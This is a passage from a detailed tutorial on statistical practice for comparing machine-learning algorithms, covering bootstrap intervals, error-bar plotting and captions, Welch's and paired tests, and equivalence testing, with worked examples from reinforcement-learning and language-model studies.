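Agarwal and colleagues recommend the **stratified bootstrap** for such data. It resamples the runs separately within each game, keeping the original number of runs for each, and then calculates the summary from all the resampled scores. With ten runs per game, the summary uses 260 scores, so chance variation in individual games partly cancels out. The interval covers only the variation between runs on these 26 games. Estimating performance on other games would require resampling the games too, which produces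 much wider intervals.

They also recommend summarizing results with the **interquartile mean**, a compromise between the mean and the median. It is the average of the middle half of the scores, pooled across all runs and games. With 260 scores, it drops the lowest 65 and the highest 65 and averages the remaining 130. The mean over games can depend almost entirely on one or two games. On a larger Atari benchmark, for example, two algorithms had rescaled scores above 50 on the game James Bond. The median has the opposite weakness, because an algorithm could score zero on nearly half the games without changing it.

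The interquartile mean gave much narrower intervals than the median and was less distorted by small samples. For an algorithm called SPR, the expected median with three runs differed from that with 100 runs by 0.05 points, which is large compared with SPR's 0.08-point improvement over a competitor. For the interquartile mean, the difference was 0.006 points.

The researchers also checked the coverage of the stratified bootstrap. They drew 10,000 sets of runs from the 200 runs of DER, calculated an interval from each, and counted how many intervals contained the value from all 200 runs. **The percentile intervals had adequate coverage from about ten runs per game but were too narrow with three.** They also tried three other ways of turning resamples into an interval, including the bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap, which is more accurate in theory but did worse than the percentile method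 with few runs. The check used only one algorithm on one benchmark. The "true" value also came from the same 200 runs as the samples, so the results for large sets look somewhat better than they should.

A stratified bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow when each game has only three runs. The amount of narrowing, given by Hesterberg's factor, depends on the number of runs in each group and not on the total. When Hesterberg taught a course for a British government department, its staff wanted to bootstrap a survey with two people in each group, which would have made the standard error too small by a factor of √(1/2). With three runs per game the factor is √(2/3), so an interval for the mean over games is about 18% too narrow. If the average is roughly normal, this implies a coverage of about 89%, compared with 92% for five runs and 94% for ten. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete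 Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) used 56 Atari games with three runs each and 50,000 resamples, but adding games or resamples does not remove the bias. For a mean, dividing the interval's half-width by the factor does.

### Rare failures

All these methods estimate the spread of scores from the observed runs, so none of them can account for a kind of result that has not yet occurred. Patterson and colleagues give an example from PuddleWorld, where about 5% of DQN runs fail badly, but all ten runs in their sample happened to be good. Four of the intervals they calculated from those runs, including the t interval and the percentile bootstrap, missed the true mean, estimated from 250 runs.

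A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose normal runs score 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and 5% of runs fail and score 0. The true mean is 95. Ten normal runs typically give a t interval of about 96 to 104, which excludes the true mean. If one of the ten runs fails, the mean drops to about 90 and the interval widens to about 67 to 113. This interval includes the true mean, but also scores that may be impossible.

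One interval in the PuddleWorld example, computed with the sample Bernstein bound, did contain the true mean. The bound makes very few assumptions about the distribution, but the interval was so wide that it covered most of the possible range. Detecting a difference between DQN and another algorithm with this method took as many as 1,000 runs, compared with 30 for the percentile bootstrap.

Patterson and colleagues conclude that the only solution is to collect more runs, and found about 20 sufficient for accurate bootstrap intervals in this case. That number seems optimistic, because if 5% of runs fail, 36% of experiments with 20 runs contain no failure, as do 21% of those with 30. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires 59 runs. Such intervals also stay wide even with more runs, because the failures are part of the algorithm's real variation. Tomilin and colleagues still had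 half-widths of about 30% of the mean with 20 seeds on their hardest tasks, where agents occasionally failed to learn anything useful.

The interquartile mean would produce a narrow interval here, but Patterson and colleagues object that it does so by discarding the failures. They saw rare catastrophic runs of DQN in nearly every environment they tested. In Lunar Lander, some agents flew away instead of landing. In Cliff World, some got stuck in a corner, and a few learned to jump off the cliff immediately in every episode. A user who trains the algorithm once would want to know about these runs. In the invented example above, the interquartile mean would be close to 100 however many runs the experimenter added.

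Patterson and colleagues report a reply from the method's inventors, who told them that the interquartile mean was meant for combining scores across many tasks. Some Atari games are trivial for current algorithms and others nearly impossible, and both can distort an average without showing much about which algorithm is better. This justifies the method for Atari but answers only part of the objection. The interquartile mean discards the lowest quarter of the pooled runs, whatever the reason for their low scores. If 5% of the runs on every game failed, it would still discard most of those failures. Agarwal and colleagues offer other summaries that keep them, such as the average of the lowest quarter of runs, and it makes sense to report one of these next to the interquartile mean.

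It also helps to report the failure rate as a separate data point with a Wilson interval, because a narrow interval around the mean doesn't show how often the algorithm might fail. For ten runs without a failure, the Wilson interval is 0 to 28%, so the results are compatible with an algorithm that fails more than a quarter of the time.

### Choosing a method

| Type of score | Runs | Method |
|---|---|---|
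| Measurement on one task | 2 | Show both scores; the t interval is usually too wide to be useful |
| Measurement on one task | 3 to about 20 | t interval, with the individual scores plotted to check for skewness and outliers |
| Measurement on one task, roughly symmetric | More than about 20 | t interval or percentile bootstrap; they should nearly agree |
| Measurement on one task, skewed | More than about 20 to 30 | Percentile bootstrap with at least 10,000 resamples |
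| Independent passes and fails | Any number | Wilson interval |
| Several passes and fails per problem | Any number | Clustered interval for new problems, or the fixed-set formula for the same problems |
| Summary of many tasks | About 10 or more per task | Stratified percentile bootstrap |
| Summary of many tasks | 3 to 5 per task | Stratified percentile bootstrap, with a warning that it is too narrow |
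| Measurement with occasional failures | As many as possible, ideally 50 or more | Percentile bootstrap for the mean, and a Wilson interval for the failure rate |

The limits of 20 and 30 runs are rules of thumb, based mainly on the Atari experiments, and strongly skewed scores need more runs. It is best to choose the method before seeing the results, because an experimenter who calculates several intervals and reports the narrowest will get one that covers the true mean less often than its stated confidence level.

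## Plotting the intervals so that they can be read correctly

The whisker or shaded band around a plotted mean can show any of several quantities that look alike on the page. Authors have to choose the one that fits their claim, and readers need to know which one is shown.

### One dataset, three error bars

The five runs from the previous section (62, 71, 58, 75 and 69) have a mean of 67. An experimenter could draw any of these bars around it:

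| Bar | Half-width | Range on the plot | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 6.9 | 60.1 to 73.9 | How much do single runs vary? |
| Standard error | 3.1 | 63.9 to 70.1 | How much would the mean vary if someone repeated the experiment? |
| 95% confidence interval | 8.6 | 58.4 to 75.6 | Which true means are compatible with these runs? |

If the bar has no label, the reader has to guess what it shows. Someone who takes the standard error for the standard deviation will think that most runs scored between 63.9 and 70.1, although only one of the five did. Someone who takes it for a 95% interval will be too sure of the true mean, because with five runs, a bar of one standard error on either side contains the true mean only about 63% of the time.

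Mistaking the standard deviation for a 95% interval does little harm here, because the two happen to be similar with five runs. With 20 runs, the standard deviation would still be about 6.9, but the 95% interval would shrink to 3.2, and the reader would think that the extra runs had not made the estimate more precise. The opposite mistake, reading a 95% interval as the standard deviation, makes an algorithm look too consistent. With 50 runs, the 95% interval is only 2.0 points on either side, while single runs vary as much as before.

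In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, the AI evaluation researcher Ian Arawjo found that nearly all the error bars in AI developers' published charts were standard errors, often without a clear label. Scale AI's leaderboard called its ± values only a "range". Anthropic described one set of bars as the result of bootstrap sampling within problems, which could mean either standard errors or intervals. The only 95% intervals Arawjo found were from METR, a research group that tests AI systems, and they were too faint to see easily. Arawjo suggests doubling a standard-error bar to get an approximate 95% interval. That works for large benchmarks, but with five runs the right factor is 2.78.

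**The 95% interval is the best default for comparing algorithms.** Readers can interpret it without knowing the number of runs, which they would need to convert a standard error into an interval. The spread of individual runs still matters, and the plot can show it separately. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a set of guidelines for software engineering systems built on language models, treats average quality, consistency between runs and the precision of the estimates as separate things to report.

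### Where most single runs fall

A **tolerance interval** is a range that, with a stated confidence, contains at least a stated share of all the runs an algorithm could produce, for example 90% of runs with 95% confidence. A standard deviation bar does not directly show what share of runs it contains, because the standard deviation is a typical distance from the mean. Patterson and colleagues describe how to calculate a tolerance interval without assuming a particular distribution. Their method takes the percentiles that enclose the chosen share of the observed runs (the 5th and 95th for 90%), then widens the range to allow for the limited number of runs.

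The table shows how the half-widths change with more runs, assuming normally distributed scores and a standard deviation that stays at 6.9.

| Runs | Standard error | 95% confidence interval | Tolerance interval (90% of runs, 95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1 | 8.6 | 29.5 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 15.9 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 13.8 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 11.3 |

As the number of runs grows, the confidence interval shrinks toward zero width, while the tolerance interval settles at the real spread of the runs. With five runs, the tolerance interval extends from about 38 to 96, so we can tell very little from five runs about where most future runs will fall. If we don't assume that scores are normally distributed, we need 46 runs before the range from the lowest score to the highest can serve as this tolerance interval.

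A tolerance interval suits questions about single runs, such as how badly an agent might turn out if a company trains only one and deploys it. It also suits claims that a new algorithm is more reliable, because those are about the spread between runs. A claim that one algorithm scores higher on average needs a confidence interval. Patterson and colleagues drew both intervals for 50 runs of DQN on Mountain Car. The confidence band was narrow, while the tolerance band, meant to hold 90% of the agents, was much wider.

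They also point out that the average curve can be smooth even if every agent behaves erratically. In their plot, the run with the median overall return fluctuated much more from step to step than the mean did. If erratic behavior matters to the user, it is worth showing a few individual runs as well as a band.

### Drawing the plot

A plot of final scores or learning curves needs only a few decisions:

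1. **Draw each mean as a point with a whisker.** A solid column from zero causes what the visualisation researchers Michael Correll and Michael Gleicher called within-the-bar bias in 2014: viewers think that values inside the column are more likely than equally distant values above it. Columns also have to start at zero, which can squeeze the differences into a small part of the plot.
2. **Show every run if there are about ten or fewer.** Small dots next to the whisker reveal a failed run or two separate clusters, which a mean and an interval hide. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* does this for an experiment with five trials per condition.
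3. **Shift the algorithms slightly sideways.** Otherwise their whiskers cover one another. The order and colors should stay the same in every panel.
4. **Use a line and a transparent band for curves.** With few runs, thin lines for the individual runs can replace the band. If more than three or four bands overlap, separate panels are easier to read. The usual band is a series of intervals, one for each point in time, and a later section covers claims about the whole curve.
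5. **Choose an axis that fits the score.** A pass rate needs an axis that stays between 0 and 100%, and its whiskers can have unequal lengths. For 8 successes in 10, the Wilson interval reaches 31 points down and 14 points up. Speed-ups are easier to compare on a logarithmic axis, where twice as fast and half as fast are equally far from 1.

The plotting software's defaults are also worth checking. Seaborn, a popular Python library, draws a 95% percentile bootstrap interval unless the user chooses something else. With only five runs, that interval would be too narrow.

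Some distortions happen before plotting. Patterson and colleagues tested the EQRC algorithm on Mountain Car with three limits on episode length. Under the shortest limit, 200 steps, it seemed to perform better and more consistently than with a limit of 10,000, because the short limit cut off the worst episodes. A reader can't see this from the error bars, so the limit belongs in the caption or the description of the experiment.

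The sharp end of a whisker also encourages viewers to treat values just inside it as possible and values just outside it as impossible. Correll and Gleicher found that people drew more accurate conclusions from gradient plots, in which the color fades beyond the 95% interval. Violin plots, whose width shows how plausible each value is, did about as well in their experiments. Arawjo proposes a gradient plot that is solid up to the 95% limit and fades through the 99% and 99.9% limits. For the five runs, the 99% and 99.9% limits would be 14.2 and 26.5 points from the mean, so the fading area would be much larger than the solid one.

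### A second panel for the difference

Most readers look at a benchmark plot to find out whether a new algorithm beats the baseline, and separate intervals show this only indirectly. A second panel can show it directly by plotting the difference between each algorithm's mean and the baseline's as a point, with a whisker for the 95% interval of that difference and a line at zero.

Suppose we compare the algorithm with a mean of 67 to a baseline with a mean of 55 and the same standard deviation, also from five runs. The main panel shows intervals from 58.4 to 75.6 and from 46.4 to 63.6, which overlap. The second panel shows a difference of 12 with an interval from about 2 to 22, which excludes zero. The next section explains how to calculate this interval, and the section after that explains why the separate intervals can overlap even when the interval for the difference excludes zero.

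Agarwal and colleagues similarly advise calculating intervals for score differences when separate intervals overlap. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces Arawjo's software package evalstats, recommends intervals for differences because comparing two systems on the same items cancels the noise they share. Course notes from the University of Edinburgh, titled *error bars*, explain that one can be sure which of two models is better without knowing precisely how good either is. If the same questions are hard for all the models, each score is an uncertain estimate of performance on new questions, but the gap between the scores may be quite stable. The main panel would then show wide whiskers and the second panel narrow ones.

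The second panel should name the baseline and mark which direction is better. Differences should stay in the units of the score, because the same gain is a larger percentage when the baseline score is lower. All the differences use the same baseline runs. If those runs were unusually poor, every other algorithm will look better than it should, so several intervals above zero are not independent evidence that the baseline is worse. Extra baseline runs make every comparison in the panel more precise.

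### Performance profiles for many tasks

A benchmark with 26 or 57 games has too many points for one plot, and a single average hides how the scores vary between games. Agarwal and colleagues recommend a **performance profile**, a curve that shows what share of all runs scored above each possible threshold. The horizontal axis is the threshold, usually a rescaled score with 1 for an average human. The height of the curve is:

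number of runs with a score above the threshold / total number of runs

Here is a small example with four games and three runs each:

| Game | Scores |
|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 |
| B | 0.6, 0.9, 0.7 |
| C | 1.1, 0.8, 1.4 |
| D | 3.0, 2.5, 4.1 |

Nine of the 12 runs score above 0.5, so the curve's height there is 75%. Five score above 1, which gives 42%, and three score above 2, which gives 25%. The curve never rises from left to right, and it reaches zero at the highest score.

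The threshold at which the curve falls to 50% is the median of all the runs, and other percentiles can be read the same way. If one algorithm's curve is higher everywhere, that algorithm has a larger share of runs above every threshold. If two curves cross, the algorithm with the higher curve on the left has fewer very poor runs, and the one with the higher curve on the right has more excellent runs. Reporting both differences can be a better summary than naming a winner.

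Earlier work on Atari plotted a similar curve, using the share of games whose average score was above the threshold. Agarwal and colleagues prefer to count individual runs because this gives an unbiased estimate, needs fewer runs and is less sensitive to outliers. In the example, changing the 4.1 to 41 would more than triple the mean over all runs but would not affect the profile at any threshold below 4.1.

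The band around a profile comes from the stratified bootstrap. Each resample gives a new curve, and at every threshold the band covers the middle 95% of the curves' heights, so the band should be read vertically. If the curve is at 42% for a score of 1 and the band reaches from 35% to 50%, then 35% to 50% is the interval for the share of runs that would beat the average human on these games. The profile doesn't show which games the runs came from, so two algorithms with identical profiles may be good at different games.

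Optimisation researchers use the same name for a different plot, which Elizabeth Dolan and Jorge Moré introduced in 2002. Its horizontal axis is a solver's running time divided by that of the fastest solver on the same problem, and the curve shows how many problems the solver solved within that factor. Because times are relative to the fastest solver, adding another solver can change all the curves.

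### What the caption should contain

A reader should be able to interpret the error bars from the caption alone. It should give:

- the type of bar (standard deviation, standard error, confidence interval or tolerance interval);
- the confidence level, and for a tolerance interval also the share of runs;
- the method, such as a t interval or a stratified percentile bootstrap with 10,000 resamples;
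- the number of runs behind each point, and the number of problems or episodes per run;
- what varied between runs, such as the seed, the data split or the sampled answers;
- any runs that the authors excluded, and why.

For the example above, the caption could read: "Large points are means of five training runs, each with a new seed for the initial weights and the environment. Whiskers are 95% t intervals and small dots are individual runs. The right panel shows the difference from the baseline with a 95% t interval for independent runs. No runs were excluded."

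The number of runs is easy to leave out. McGill University's *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* asks for the exact number of training and evaluation runs. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, extracted 27,723 results from 885 papers on graph learning (machine learning on networks of connected items) and had to assume four runs when the number was unavailable. Papers often gave the number of runs in an appendix, and their wording varied so much that smaller language models could not extract it reliably.

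A figure that mixes several types of error bar needs a label for each. One figure in *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* shows standard deviations over 20 runs in one panel and 95% intervals over 10 runs in others, and its caption identifies both.

### Conference rules and how often papers follow them

NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, rejects papers submitted without its checklist. In item 7, authors state whether their paper reports error bars "suitably and correctly defined", or other appropriate information about statistical significance. Under the guidelines for this item, they should explain which sources of variation the bars capture, how they calculated the bars and what they assumed. They should also make clear whether a bar is a standard deviation or a standard error, and avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values such as negative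 error rates.

The guidelines allow one-sigma bars if the authors label them. If the authors have not checked that the errors are normally distributed, the guidelines recommend reporting two-sigma bars rather than claiming a "96%" confidence interval. This is sensible, because with few runs two standard errors give much less than 96% coverage. An accurate label for such a bar is "two standard errors".

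Authors may answer "No" if they justify it, and the checklist gives high computing costs as an acceptable reason. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) answers "No" because repeating the training of a large language model is often too expensive. It reports single runs but checks whether the same trends appear with different model sizes and numbers of machines. Consistent trends are useful evidence, though they do not measure how much the results of one configuration vary between seeds. *Rethinking Ratio-Based Trust Regions for Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) answers "Yes" and explains that its captions name the type of interval for each kind of result.

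How often papers report uncertainty depends on the field. Ritzert found that the share of graph-learning papers giving standard deviations for more than 30% of their results rose from 36.4% in 2017 to about 80% in 2022 and has not increased since. Reporting is much rarer for language models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 articles from 2018 to 2024 that introduced benchmarks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports, though practice may have improved since then. Neither survey measures how many papers follow the NeurIPS item by labeling their bars correctly.

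It is also unclear how much checklists help. When NeurIPS first used one in 2019, 36% of submissions marked error bars as not applicable to their results, according to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020). *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) analysed 56,800 papers from five conferences and found that documentation was already improving before the checklists arrived. One exception was the description of hardware at NeurIPS, which had been rising by 0.8 percentage points a year and then rose by 11.7. Error bars were not among the seven items the study tracked, and extra runs take far more effort than describing hardware.

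In *standard error of what now*, the machine-learning researcher Ben Recht (2025) objects to the checklist rules on error bars. The 2021 checklist had one line about them, which had grown into a long paragraph by 2024. Recht sees no evidence that this improved the papers, and finds it odd that authors must explain their normal approximations but need not release their code. On a test with 15 hard mathematics questions, Recht would read the answers instead, because even one correct solution could be interesting.

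That argument is fair when the claim is that a model can solve a certain kind of problem, since a single correct solution is enough. But a claim that one model solves more problems than another is about averages, and reading the answers from one run does not show whether the ranking would hold in a second. Recht accepts a version of this point, saying it is good to check whether a result is stable or varies wildly, as it can in reinforcement learning.

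## Testing the difference between two algorithms

The claim that algorithm A beats algorithm B is about the difference between their true means, so it needs **one interval for that difference** or a test of whether the difference could be zero. If the interval lies entirely above zero, the runs support the claim, and the ends of the interval show how small or large A's advantage might be.

### Welch's t-test

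The usual method for independent runs is **Welch's t-test**, which B. L. Welch published in 1947. Unlike the older Student's t-test, it does not assume that both algorithms have the same standard deviation. It needs only the mean, standard deviation and number of runs for each algorithm.

Colas and colleagues ran two variants of DDPG ten times each on Half-Cheetah. Both variants explore by adding random noise, one to the agent's actions and the other to the parameters of its neural network.

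| Variant | Runs | Mean return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action noise | 10 | 3,690 | 1,086 |
| Parameter noise | 10 | 5,323 | 1,454 |

1. The difference is 5,323 − 3,690 = 1,633.
2. The squared standard errors are 1,086² / 10 = 117,940 and 1,454² / 10 = 211,412.
3. The standard error of the difference is the square root of their sum, √329,352 = 574. The squares add up even though we subtract the means, because an error in either mean changes the difference.
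4. The t-statistic is 1,633 / 574 = 2.85.
5. The degrees of freedom, which determine the t multiplier, are (a + b)² / (a² / (n₁ − 1) + b² / (n₂ − 1)), where a and b are the squared standard errors and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of runs. This gives 16.7. It would be 18 if the standard deviations were equal.
6. The two-sided p-value for these numbers is about 0.011.
7. The 95% multiplier is 2.113, so the half-width is 2.113 × 574 = 1,213, and the interval runs from about **420 to 2,846**.

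The paper reports p = 0.0037 for this comparison, but recomputing the test from its means and standard deviations gives 0.011. A one-sided test would give about 0.006, so that doesn't explain the gap either. Both the reported and recomputed values are below 0.05, but only the reported one is below 0.01.

The 95% interval excludes zero exactly when the two-sided p-value is below 0.05, because both use the same standard error and degrees of freedom. The interval also shows the size of the gain, which could be anything from 11% to 77% of the action-noise variant's mean. These runs support the claim that parameter noise is better on this task, but say little about how much better. (The variants' separate 95% intervals overlap slightly.)

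In Python, SciPy's function `ttest_ind` runs the older equal-variance test unless the user sets `equal_var=False`.

### How often the tests find differences that do not exist

In the same 2018 paper, Colas and colleagues tested one DDPG program against itself, labeling the two sides "Algo1" and "Algo2" and revealing that they were the same code only after giving the results. One looked better on the plot, and the 95% intervals around the two learning curves overlapped little. The test gave p = 0.031, and a bootstrap interval for the difference, from 259 to 1,564, also excluded zero.

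The calculation was correct, and a threshold of 0.05 allows some false positives. But the real rate can be higher than 5%, and not only for the bootstrap. When the researchers repeatedly split their 42 runs of one algorithm into small groups, Welch's test had a false positive rate somewhat above 5%. The scores seemed to form two clusters, which may explain why. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats the result as a warning specific to that study, not as proof that one test is always best.

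Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) later tested more cases in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They simulated scores from three distributions: a normal one, a skewed one with a long tail of high scores, and one with two clusters. They also used real scores from 192 runs each of SAC and TD3, two popular learning algorithms, on Half-Cheetah. For each pair of distributions, they shifted the scores so that both had the same mean, or the same median for tests that they treated as comparing medians. They then drew a small sample from each, applied a test with a threshold of 0.05, and repeated this 1,000 times. Every significant result was a false positive, so a well-calibrated test should give one in about 5% of repetitions.

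| Test | How it works | Few runs | Skewed scores or unequal spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's t-test | Divides the gap between means by its standard error, assuming equal spreads | Close to 5% for normal scores | Up to about 10% |
| Welch's t-test | The same, without assuming equal spreads | Always slightly lower than Student's | Up to about 10% |
| Mann-Whitney test | Ranks all the scores and compares the ranks | Cannot reach 0.05 with two or three runs each | Often far above 5%, in some cases rising with more runs |
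| Permutation test | Shuffles the algorithm labels and checks how often the gap is as large | Too high below about five runs | Similar to the t-tests with more runs |
| Bootstrap | Checks whether a percentile interval for the difference excludes zero | Far too high; needs more than 40 runs | Similar to the t-tests with many runs |

The bootstrap test gives too many false positives with few runs because its intervals are too narrow. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) works out the case of two runs per algorithm. The 95% percentile interval then extends from the smallest to the largest difference between any run of A and any run of B, so it excludes zero whenever both runs of one algorithm beat both runs of the other. Two equal algorithms produce this result in two of the six possible orderings, a false positive rate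 of one in three. The rate falls with more runs, but Colas and colleagues advise against the bootstrap test with fewer than 50. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, also found high failure rates for bootstrap intervals with few seeds.

This also explains why the bootstrap can seem more sensitive than it is. When the true difference was half a standard deviation, the bootstrap detected it with five runs in 21% of the simulations and Welch's test in 9%. But much of that advantage came from the bootstrap's tendency to find a difference whether or not one existed. The first comparison of DDPG variants, with five runs each, shows the same effect in real data. The paper's bootstrap interval was 795 to 2,692, while Welch's interval, recomputed from the paper's summary numbers, is −364 to 3,128 and includes zero.

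The high rate for the permutation test is surprising, because an exact version cannot exceed its threshold if both algorithms have the same distribution of scores. With two runs each, there are only six ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.33 and an exact test cannot find a difference. The study's code rejected about 30% of the time in this situation, so it seems to have counted the most extreme result as significant. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) notes that with three runs per method, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/20, which only just reaches 0.05.

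Researchers often choose the Mann-Whitney test when scores are not normally distributed. The simulations show that this can mislead them if the two algorithms' score distributions have different shapes. Suppose A and B have the same median, but A's scores are symmetric and B's have a long upper tail. B's lower scores are then bunched just below the median, while A's extend much further down, so a run of B beats a run of A more than half the time. The test is more likely to detect this tendency as the number of runs grows. A significant result is a false positive for a claim about medians, even though the test has correctly detected which algorithm usually wins.

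*When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) uses the Mann-Whitney test because some algorithms had runs that crashed early and the baseline's scores formed several clusters on one task. With 50 to 100 seeds per method, the test has plenty of data, but it does not test the difference between the interquartile means that the paper reports. A paper should test the quantity it reports.

Welch's test was among the most robust in the simulations, but it gave about 10% false positives when comparing normal scores with skewed ones that had twice the standard deviation, even with large samples. For the real SAC and TD3 scores, only a rank-based relative of the Mann-Whitney test showed a slight increase in false positives. Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's test with a stricter threshold, such as 0.01, when the shape of the distribution is uncertain.

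### Paired comparisons

Welch's test treats all the runs as independent. A **paired comparison** matches each score of A with a score of B from the same conditions, such as the same test question or random map. It then analyses the difference within each pair, which cancels the noise the two scores share.

The calculation is the t interval for one data point, applied to the n differences, with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Its standard error is:

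√((s₁² + s₂² − 2 × r × s₁ × s₂) / n)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations, and r is the correlation between the paired scores, which is 0 if the scores are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly. At r = 0, the formula gives the same standard error as Welch's. If the standard deviations are equal, pairing multiplies the standard error by √(1 − r).

Take the two algorithms from the previous section, with means of 67 and 55, standard deviations of 6.9 and five runs each:

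| | Independent runs | Paired runs, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the difference | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Degrees of freedom | 8 | 4 |
| t multiplier | 2.31 | 2.78 |
| 95% interval | 2 to 22 | 8 to 16 |

Independent runs would need a sample ten times as large to reach the same standard error. But pairing also halves the degrees of freedom, which increases the multiplier. With equal spreads, pairing typically narrows the interval only if r is above about 0.14 with ten pairs, 0.31 with five, or 0.58 with three. A negative correlation makes the paired interval wider, and Welch's interval would then be too narrow because it ignores the dependence.

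**Using the same seeds for both algorithms does not guarantee that their results are highly correlated.** *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), which studies a simulated economy with several learning agents, shows that the gain from sharing seeds depends on how strongly the outcomes under the same seed are correlated. Sharing seeds helps if the seed fixes something that affects both algorithms in a similar way, such as the map or the train/test split. It may not help if the seed only starts a random number stream that the algorithms use differently. For example, if A draws one extra number at the start, all its later random events may differ from B's.

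*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* ran each of its algorithms with the same 50 seeds and compared them seed by seed. Three of the algorithms generated the environment's randomness from the seed in the same way. The two that used neural networks first created a separate random stream for their initial weights, so the same seed may not give them the same events as the other three. Colas and colleagues treat reinforcement-learning runs as unpaired. Agarwal and colleagues note that a fixed seed may not even reproduce a run of the same algorithm, because calculations on graphics processors can vary.

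The experimenter should therefore decide whether to pair the scores based on the experiment's design, before seeing the scores. A paired analysis of unrelated scores is still valid, but usually gives a wider interval than an unpaired analysis. Sorting both lists of scores and matching them by rank is not valid, because it creates a correlation that the experiment did not have.

Pairing is especially useful for comparing language models, because they can all answer the same questions. If each answer is scored as right or wrong and the two models have similar accuracy, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is approximately √(d/n), where n is the number of questions and d is the share of questions on which exactly one model is right. Questions that both models get right or both get wrong do not increase it.

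Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared GPTQ and AWQ, two methods of compressing a model by storing its parameters with fewer bits. They scored 74.28% and 73.70% on 1,000 school mathematics problems. Switching from GPTQ to AWQ changed 9.1% of the answers from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. With disagreement on 17.7% of the questions, the paired standard error for one pass through the problems is 1.3 points, compared with 2.0 if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. Pairing reduces the standard error more when the models agree more often.

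A paired interval reflects only the variation between its pairs. Both compression methods use a small random sample of text to adjust the compressed model, and in five of eight comparisons, changing only that sample reversed which method came out ahead. Knopov and Shvai found a similar problem in simulations of image classifiers. They resampled only the test images and kept the trained models fixed. When the seed had a large effect, the nominal 95% interval for the difference between two training methods contained the true value only about 53% of the time, and adding training runs did not improve this coverage.

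### Significance tests or intervals

Colas and colleagues want researchers to support claims of superiority with a statistical test, to make results more reproducible. A test with a threshold limits how often researchers report an improvement that does not exist, and the simulations show which tests stay within that limit. The 2018 example shows how easily a plot can make two identical algorithms look different.

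Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting confidence intervals and effect sizes, such as the improvement over a baseline, instead of using significance tests. They object to dividing results into "significant" and "not significant", and note that people often take a non-significant result to mean that there is no effect and a significant one to mean that the effect matters. With enough data, even a trivial difference becomes significant.

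The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A reader who wants a yes-or-no decision can get the result of the Welch test by checking whether the Welch interval includes zero. The interval also shows how large the difference could be. Differences of 1 ± 0.8 and 30 ± 24 have the same p-value, but only the second could be a large improvement. A threshold helps when someone must make many decisions, such as whether to keep each proposed change to a training program, because it limits how many useless changes they accept. Without one, they could justify almost any change as "compatible with an improvement".

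Researchers who report intervals still have to calculate them correctly. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* explains that its few training runs limit its statistical tests, so it relies on effect sizes and intervals instead. It bootstraps some of these intervals from each method's runs, which makes them too narrow with three runs.

For a comparison on one task, it makes sense to report the difference with its Welch interval, or with a paired interval if the design supports one. The p-value can go next to it if the experimenter chose the test and threshold in advance.

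### Showing that two algorithms are about equally good

Researchers often want to claim that a new method, perhaps a faster or simpler one, performs as well as an established one. A non-significant difference cannot support this claim. With five runs of each DDPG variant, Welch's interval for the difference included both zero and a gain of almost 90% over the action-noise variant. With ten runs each, the difference was significant.

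In *BUDGETBENCH*, Rao and Jaggi (2026) asked a language model 50 questions about long texts, giving it either the whole text or a shorter selection of relevant passages. The model scored seven points lower when given the selection, with a paired confidence interval from 17 points lower to two points higher. The interval includes both zero and a serious loss, and Rao and Jaggi state that the result establishes neither equality nor the absence of a loss.

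A claim of equality needs an **equivalence margin**, the largest difference that would be too small to matter in practice. No experiment can show that a difference is exactly zero, but one can show that it is smaller than the margin. The standard procedure is called two one-sided tests, or TOST, and comes from drug research, where manufacturers must show that a generic medicine reaches the bloodstream about as well as the original:

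1. Choose the margin before the experiment, for example ±2 points.
2. Test whether the difference is above −2, with a threshold of 0.05.
3. Test whether it is below +2, with the same threshold.
4. Declare the algorithms equivalent only if both tests succeed.

Running the two one-sided tests at the 5% level is the same as checking whether the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. The level is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side. The true difference can be outside the margin on only one side, so the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is at most about 5%.

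| 90% interval, margin ±2 points | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −0.9 to 1.1 | Equivalent |
| 0.3 to 1.6 | Equivalent, although A is probably slightly better |
| −3.0 to 4.0 | Undecided; the experiment is too small |
| 2.5 to 6.0 | A is better by more than the margin |

An interval can exclude zero and still show equivalence, as in the second row. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared a small model that adjusts the sound of music with a larger commercial model. On a five-point rating scale, the 90% interval for the difference was 0.002 to 0.229. This excludes zero but lies inside the paper's margin of ±0.25, so the models counted as equivalent. With a margin of ±0.2, the test would not have shown equivalence.

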